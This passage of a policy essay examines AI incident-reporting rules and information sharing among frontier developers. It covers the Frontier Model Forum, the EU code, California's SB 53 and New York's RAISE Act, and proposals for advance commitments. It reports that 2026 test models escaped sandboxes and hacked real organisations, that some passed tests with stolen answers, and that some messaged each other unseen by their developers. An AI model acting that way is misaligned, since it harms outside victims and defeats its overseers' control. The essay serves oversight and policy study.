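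The main forum is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its director told Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is Elon Musk's xAI.

The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, about 20 months after the forum was set up. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, company experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what the members would share voluntarily. The caution is understandable, since competitors that exchange confidential information can run into competition law. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

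- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as hacking or acting autonomously

The list does not include accidents in a member's own tests. If a model unexpectedly broke into another company during a test, that might count as evidence of a capability of concern, but a member that preferred not to share it could say it had only set the test up incorrectly.

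The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains deadlines. A commenter quoted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that this also made it impossible to tell how the members would enforce it, "if at all". The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of techniques for defeating safeguards. Outsiders cannot check this as they could check whether a publisher had put a COVID-19 paper in PubMed Central.

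Some signs suggest that the forum works when its members face a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly used it to exchange methods for detecting Chinese companies that were copying their models, according to a Bloomberg story cited in the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*. Anthropic also passes on what it learns about criminals and other people who misuse its models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In both cases the information was about somebody else's wrongdoing. Telling competitors about one's own failure is much less attractive, just as a researcher has less to gain from publishing a negative result.

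The forum treats sharing with governments as voluntary too. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers briefing officials informally, on terms both sides find useful, and asks for clearer legal protection for developers that do this. Congress may provide some protection through a draft House bill, which would extend until 2035 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

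### Reporting by law

Legislators have gone further than the voluntary pledges and defined events that a developer must report to officials.

| | EU AI Act, with its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
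| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident", defined as in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

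The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and what they might do about them, "without undue delay". A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send a follow-up report at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that.

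OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so the Act binds it but the code's deadlines do not.

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
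- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves the term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

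The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only these larger developers can be fined, and the maximum fine for the smallest of them is 0.2% of annual revenue.

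SB 53 also does not mention passing incident reports to other developers, which would matter in a fast-moving crisis. The state may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, with the details anonymised and combined. A developer about to repeat another's mistake could therefore learn of it a year later, and in too little detail to use. WHO's private copies of COVID-19 manuscripts had a similar weakness, although their authors were free to publish.

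New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). A company that is slow to decide therefore has longer to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* sets out the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. New York could then tighten its requirements without a new law.

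Illinois has enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three laws could be short-lived. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and a Senate draft would also override state laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

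### Four companies, one summer

Developers test how well their models can hack by having them attack made-up targets, usually with the models' normal safeguards switched off. These exercises are supposed to be isolated from the internet, but in 2026 several were not isolated, or did not stay isolated, and models attacked real organisations.

| Developer | When it knew | How the public found out |
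|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By 21 July | Hugging Face, the victim, announced a breach on 16 July without knowing its source; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic | 24 July for three incidents, August for a fourth | Anthropic announced three on 30 July and the fourth in September |
| Meta | Not public | Meta confirmed one incident to journalists on 5 August |
| Google | July | Google confirmed three incidents in September, after a newspaper asked |

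Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and data. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days later. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

OpenAI's first account was incomplete. On 24 July, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described growing calls for the company to explain how its models had escaped. Four days later, an executive at a second technology firm said the intruder had also compromised one of that firm's customers, according to a Reuters story listed by the AI Incident Database. By the end of the month, OpenAI had acknowledged that the incident affected more organisations than the company had first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI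 Model Test Escape*, 2026). In early August, OpenAI's researchers added that the models had been exchanging messages and helping one another before the breach, without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic gave the most precise dates, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began searching its test records on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. It found three incidents the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three organisations affected. When it published its findings on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The earliest incident dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing about the intrusion.

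Meta said far less. The Information exclusively reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August. According to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the spokesperson blamed an error by Irregular, the same contractor. Meta did not name the company its model had attacked. It promised a full retrospective after its investigation, but Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the initial statement brief and vague.

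Google waited the longest to disclose its incidents, at least seven weeks. It knew of all three in July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, as Willison (2026) wrote on 18 September. Google said it had not thought public disclosure was warranted, because its model had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time once it identified the target as real.

Google's reasoning has some merit, since companies do not normally announce every security lapse, and many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. But the incidents would have interested people outside the three companies involved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had left open whether the problem was limited to one or two developers or existed across the industry, and Google had part of the answer. Google also judged the harm too small by its own standard, and it had an obvious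 interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Whether the laws applied

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the California authorities had concluded that OpenAI's incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the only category that might have applied was a model deceiving its developer.

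*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through that category step by step. OpenAI's models got around the limits on their test and tried to pass it with stolen answers, which might count as deception or might just be using every available means to finish the task. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the wording of the statute favours Arnold and Llerena's reading. The last condition, a materially greater risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena conclude that a report was arguably not required.

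Anthropic's incidents fit the best-known American law on reporting AI incidents even less well. In its September account, Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal what they had done. If that is true, they broke into several organisations without triggering the law. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception, or pointed to a greater risk, until someone has investigated it. Under the law, developers therefore have to settle that question before they report, although reports are meant to help officials settle it.

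The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so New York's 72-hour deadline would probably have made no difference if it had already been in force.

The European code looks like a better match, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require anyone to be hurt. It is less clear whether the duty covers an unreleased model in an internal test, or an attack that harmed nobody in Europe. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August, after at least three of the companies knew of incidents. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so any of the companies could have filed one without the public knowing. Google's public silence is therefore not evidence that it broke the code.

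### Whether developers warned one another

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its agreement. If the agreement had worked as a warning system, OpenAI would have told the others privately as soon as it understood what its models had done, and they would have checked their own tests.

However, Anthropic, the only developer to have explained what prompted its search, says it was responding to OpenAI's public announcement two days earlier. No known law or pledge required OpenAI to make that announcement. The company then used its own public post to encourage other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic's July account mentions no warning through the forum or any other private channel, but the forum's exchanges are confidential, so the companies may also have communicated privately.

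Irregular may have been a more useful channel than the forum. By 27 July it knew that one client's tests had been exposed to the internet, and it had good reason to check its other clients' tests. Meta confirmed its incident nine days later. A contractor that works for several developers can spot a shared fault that none of them would see alone, whether or not Irregular alerted Meta in this case. None of the pledges or laws described here requires such contractors to warn their other clients.

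On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also disclosed that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute had no commercial reason to keep this quiet, but it had to admit a failure in its own test.

### The price of reporting quickly

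In its July post, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to have believed it. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had said, and blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

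The July post involved the same trade-off as preprints. Readers got a warning two months before the full analysis was ready, but the explanation that came with it was too favorable to Anthropic. The early warning mattered more than the flawed explanation, because other developers could check their tests for a route to the internet without knowing why Anthropic's models had behaved as they did. Both California's law and the European code allow early reports to be corrected later. The law lets developers amend a report after filing it, and the code provides for follow-up reports.

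Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had also missed an incident. In August the company found that it had overlooked a set of records from test runs with internet access, which included a break-in from January. If it hadn't checked again, the victim might never have heard about the intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

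Politicians responded by proposing stricter rules. A letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules requiring disclosure of tests of the most advanced models. In September, California's governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and are not yet law. They include wider incident reporting and a state power to order a model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

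### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic found the overlooked records while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate the incidents. Bringing in an outside investigator therefore improved the company's disclosure before the investigator started work. The agreement gave METR wide access to test records and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. It initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to consent to any extension.

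In October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

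Under every reporting rule described so far, the developer decides whether something reportable has happened. These agreements address that weakness because an evaluator with access to the records can disagree. The comparison with banks is limited, since METR's right to be there comes from a contract with the company it is examining, while a bank examiner's comes from the law. OpenAI's right to ask for delays would matter most in a crisis, when a few weeks can make a report useless. Meta and Google, which said the least about their incidents over the summer, are not part of either arrangement.

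### A channel between Washington and Beijing

A serious incident could also affect people in countries that have no authority over the developer. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Until then, the agreements between developers had not included both American and Chinese companies, because the Frontier Model Forum has only American members.

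Governments can use a channel for AI incidents to share only what they know. No general federal law requires American developers to report incidents to the federal government, and California may forward a report but does not have to. Chinese officials limited COVID-19 research in early 2020 despite existing commitments to share, which is a reason for caution. The same difficulty will arise with AI whenever either government thinks that an incident at one of its companies would embarrass it or reveal a military advantage.

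## Whether advance commitments would make AI developers share in a crisis

The pledges that AI developers had signed before the summer of 2026 had little visible effect on what they disclosed, but those pledges were vague. The case for a better one borrows from medicine:

1. In a crisis, everyone would benefit if developers shared what they knew.
2. Developers would hesitate to share, for reasons that an earlier promise can remove.
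3. Developers that had made such a promise would keep it.

If all of this is true, developers should promise now what they will share later.

The release of the first coronavirus genome is good evidence that sharing becomes more valuable in an emergency. But none of the journals and funders that signed the Joint Statement had caused the outbreak. In an AI crisis, the company with the most useful information would probably be the one whose model had caused the harm. Sharing that information might benefit people overall but lose the company customers or help someone sue it. The company's position would be closer to that of the Chinese government in early 2020 than to that of a signatory such as Wellcome.

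The journals' assurance about preprints dealt with one fear that made researchers hesitate, but that fear was largely out of date. Few authors posted preprints, and many still worried about rivals or mistakes. GISAID did better with virus sequences because its terms gave laboratories some protection against rivals. An AI developer's promise could settle in advance whom to call, what to send and whether the other companies would do the same, but it could not make an admission less embarrassing.

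Signatories of the Joint Statement mostly kept the promises that took little effort and were under their own control. They opened most of their papers but did much worse on sharing preprints and data, which depended on researchers. AI developers are better placed to keep such promises because the company that signs also holds the test records and the model.

Competition is the larger worry. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it. It gives Anthropic as one example, because the company's 2026 safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A pledge can help only companies that would act if others did, not those that would rather not act at all.

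### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each hold information about a crisis and must decide whether to share it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in both tables are invented. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and A's number comes first.

In an assurance game, each company wants to share if the other does:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
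| **A withholds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 1 by sharing and 2 by withholding. If B shares with probability *p*, A gets an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) by sharing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by withholding, so sharing is better when *p* is above one half. A pledge can work here without any penalty if it convinces each company that the other is more likely to share than not. Publishers were probably in this position when they removed their paywalls.

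In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by withholding, whatever the other does:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies withhold and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both shared. A pledge alone doesn't change this, because A does better by breaking it even when it is certain that B will keep it. If the chance of detection is *q*, a penalty of *f* points makes sharing the better choice when *q* × *f* is more than 1. With a one in two chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

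Legal risk can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose that sharing with a competitor exposes a company to lawsuits, which lowers its payoff by 1.5 points. In the assurance game, two companies that share now get 2.5 each, but either could get 3 by withholding while the other shares. Withholding is now the better choice whatever the other company does. If Congress removed the legal risk, a pledge could work again.

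Neither table accounts for time. Incidents usually happen to one company first, so A shares now and gets something back only when B has an incident of its own. A therefore has to trust B more than it would in a simultaneous exchange. The delay also lets A impose a modest penalty by no longer warning a company that never warns anyone else.

### What developers could share

| Information | Closer to | Why |
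|---|---|---|
| Security flaws that several developers have | Assurance game | Attackers can use the same technique against all of them |
| Safety methods | Assurance game, mostly | Each developer avoids repeating work, unless the method also makes a product better |
| Incident facts | Both | Other developers need the cause, but the admission harms the company that makes it |
| Test results | Prisoner's dilemma, mostly | They can show rivals what an unreleased model can do |
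| Model weights | Prisoner's dilemma | The developer would be giving away its product |

Facts about incidents are the most important and the hardest to classify. A developer that finds a vulnerability in widely used testing software has little reason to hide it, but may want to hide how it found out. Developers also have less reason for secrecy once outsiders know that something has happened. After Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, OpenAI could keep only its own part in the break-in secret. A pledge is therefore weakest in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful.

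AI developers can share test results more easily when the model is already on sale. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of what competitors can do together. Results for a model still in training could reveal a company's plans, but they may be the results that matter in a crisis.

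Pledges should not ask developers to share model weights. Each extra copy is another that could be stolen, so the public has nearly as much interest as the developer in preventing copies. Investigators who need to examine a model can do so on the developer's computers.

### A convener, a trigger and a recipient

Wellcome was well placed to organise the Joint Statement because it had money, prestige and a list of contacts from 2016, and it did not compete with the journals. The Frontier Model Forum has the contacts, but its members are competing developers, all of them American. Felstead would add direct agreements between developers, which could contain binding commitments.

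The British government has also offered itself as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its AI Security Institute tests models and does not sell them. Britain is not entirely neutral, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it has less at stake than the United States or China.

Whoever takes the job should start before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, which found that people built the response networks during each crisis. Wellcome's old mailing list was a partial exception. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check its contacts with developers now, which would take very few resources.

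Deciding what would trigger a commitment is harder. When WHO declared an emergency, every signatory learned of it on the same day, and they did not have to agree among themselves that it had begun. Nobody makes such declarations about AI. Existing laws leave the developer to decide whether an incident qualifies, and mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or find that someone has stolen a copy of the model's weights, without ever learning what harm followed.

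They propose a short list of events that would count as international emergencies without proof of harm. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which a government must report any case of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. The AI list has three entries:

- a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- someone steals a model's weights
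- a developer loses control of a model

For other incidents, further questions include whether several small ones have the same cause and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness in other systems. European rules already require financial firms to count computer failures together if they share a root cause. A similar rule might have caught the break-ins of summer 2026, which looked minor individually. Anthropic and Meta had even used the same contractor.

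Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The criteria worked better on sudden, severe events than on harm that builds up slowly, such as psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem doesn't start on a particular day that could prompt an alert, so Gomez's team suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud.

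Someone also has to be able to use the shared information. WHO received more manuscripts than it could read. A few AI developers would send far fewer reports, but each might rest on millions of test records that only specialists can interpret. Under a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, developers would report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, licensed auditors would also look for incidents, and each violation would carry a $1 million fine. The auditors would raise the chance of detection, which is useful in a prisoner's dilemma, but a leading developer could easily afford the fine.

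Mengesha and colleagues complain that reporting laws assume governments can trace, contain and repair whatever companies report. They listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against scenarios. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13, and that in some scenarios where developers lose control of a model, the response would fail without 12 of the 13. The ratings are the team's own, with at most two per item, so the numbers are only illustrative. The general point still holds, because a warning is of little use to an office that can't act on it.

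### Legal protection for those who share

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead thinks exchanging incident reports would probably be lawful in the United States, since a court would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. The risk is greater if companies also exchange prices or release dates. It is greatest if they agree to pause development together, because courts normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the benefits. An advance commitment would therefore be safer if it covered only information and left each company to decide alone whether to stop anything.

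Uncertainty may deter companies even from lawful sharing. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the mere perception of risk can deter them, and another in Just Security calls antitrust fears "a central factor" in keeping AI developers from working together on security risks. The uncertainty is real, since the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, but the Frontier Model Forum's members still signed their information-sharing agreement three months later. A company can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no leading developer had done so for safety work. He suggests that they feared an inconclusive answer, but companies that badly wanted to share would probably have asked anyway.

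Reform proposals are usually modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from legal claims, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat. The law might already cover the technical details of an AI model's break-in, but probably not evidence that a model had deceived its developer. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, said the law could arguably cover much of what AI needs but would benefit from an update.

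The law may expire before it gets one. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, sometimes after a further lapse. The current renewal ends on 11 December 2026. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reported in early November that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. A change of committee leaders in 2027 could end the deadlock, but the current renewal ends before then.

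Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the stalemate, though he thought the stalemate might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. If he is right, companies that already trust one another will keep sharing without firm legal protection, and the lack of it will most affect new arrangements, such as those between AI developers.

Two proposals would directly protect AI developers that collaborate on certain security risks. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). It would give developers that collaborate in good faith an "affirmative defense" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026), which a company normally has to prove after someone has sued it. An amendment that Representative Latta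 offered in the House goes further. Under it, sharing information about these risks would not violate antitrust law at all, and neither would some coordinated delays (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). A cautious lawyer would find the House version more reassuring, but companies could also abuse it more easily.

One supporter of the Senate bill, quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), said that companies protected from legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Companies would still have other reasons to stay silent. If a developer's model broke into a victim's systems, an antitrust exemption would not stop the victim from suing, and a prompt, honest report could be the victim's best evidence. Aviation authorities encourage pilots to report near misses by investigating them without assigning blame. But complete immunity would be too generous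 to a careless AI developer. Legislators could instead bar victims from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

### Secrets and dangerous details

Some information should stay private even if sharing it is legal. A company that has spent heavily on a model can reasonably object to telling competitors, months before release, what the model will do. The industry has already criticised the data-sharing requirements in the House draft.

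Publication can also be dangerous. If a developer described a working method for getting around its safeguards, attackers could try it on every other model before the other developers had a fix. An account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen might help others do the same. Medicine had a mild form of this problem, and bioRxiv and medRxiv screened preprints for biosecurity threats. But most COVID-19 research did more good the more people read it, while the most useful details about an AI crisis may also be the most harmful.

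A developer could address much of this concern by sharing technical details confidentially, only with companies that have the same weakness and officials who could act. GISAID showed that data can be shared quickly and widely even when access is restricted.

Confidentiality also makes it easier not to warn anyone, because outsiders cannot tell whether a warning was sent. A sensible compromise would be for companies to announce within days that an incident had happened and what kind it was, but keep the dangerous details private until a date fixed in advance. A company that wanted more time would have to request it, ideally from an outside party.

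### Emergency planning and the Manchester Compact

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect and respond to sudden threats from AI. They argue that, before an emergency begins, the government may need certain information, such as the location of the largest data centres, and certain powers, such as the ability to shut one down quickly. It would then rely less on the goodwill of a company in trouble, though a list of data centres would not show what had gone wrong inside one.

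Mengesha and colleagues object to plans built around a few predicted disasters. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. The journals made a similar mistake in 2016 when they promised free access only to material about Zika. A promise to share certain kinds of information, whatever the cause of the crisis, would be more likely to cover the next one.

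*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, proposes that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities and which results would trigger a stronger response. It describes China's emergency management system, which assigns responsibilities and moves resources quickly, as a foundation for dealing with AI. China already had that system in early 2020, when officials took control of what scientists could publish. An emergency plan that gives officials more power should also protect the people who report bad news.

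The most prominent new proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
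- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In a letter published the same day, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the methods are unproven, developers need to learn from one another's failures, which gave the institute good reason to want more openness.

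"Quick to report incidents" is as vague as anything in the Joint Statement, with no deadline, recipient or definition of an incident. The compact is only an outline, and negotiators could still add these. In the same announcement, the British government promised to pass a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or face fines, but Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a British AI law. Companies may therefore not face a binding British rule for some time.

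Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the Frontier Model Forum. But governments would sign the compact, while companies hold the information. Research funders had the same problem when they signed pledges to share data that researchers held. It would help if each government agreed to put the reporting duty into its own law, or if developers signed a separate text specifying exactly what they would send.

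### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, companies A, B and C all use the same software to isolate their models from the internet. A model at A, working on a routine programming task, finds a flaw in the software, gets online and copies some files to a rented server. Nobody is hurt, so A probably has no duty to report under California's law.

In one version, the companies have no agreement. In the other, they have promised to alert one another and a government institute within two hours if a model gets online without permission. They have also agreed to keep technical details confidential and to publish a short notice within three days. Congress has passed an antitrust exemption for such alerts.

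| Hours after the alarm | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer at A stops the model | The same |
| 2 | The engineer tells a manager, who calls A's lawyers | A sends a five-line alert, without knowing the cause |
| 5 | The lawyers ask whether A may contact its competitors | B decides by itself to take its models off the software; C searches its records |
| 10 | A's executives decide to wait until they know the cause | C finds that one of its own models got out two days earlier |
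| 18 | A finds the flaw and tells the software's maker | A tells the maker, B, C and the institute, which asks the hosting company to freeze both servers |
| 30 | A model at B gets out through the same flaw | B is still off the software |
| 72 | A publishes an account after a journalist calls | A and C publish short notices and withhold the details of the flaw until the maker has fixed it |

B gets its warning 70 hours earlier in the second version, mostly because questions such as whether the event counts and whether a call to a competitor is legal were settled in advance. The alert is also useful before anyone understands the incident, just as laboratories could use the coronavirus genome before doctors understood the disease.

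Under the agreement, B would have stopped its work unnecessarily if A's alarm had been false, and after several false alarms it might start ignoring alerts. The companies could reduce this risk by labelling early alerts as unconfirmed and quickly withdrawing mistaken ones.

Most of the benefit disappears if the manager at A records the event at hour 2 as a network fault, perhaps sincerely, and sends no alert. B then gets no warning, regardless of what A has signed. An outside evaluator with access to A's records might send the alert instead, but A would have to grant that access, and the right to use it, before the incident.
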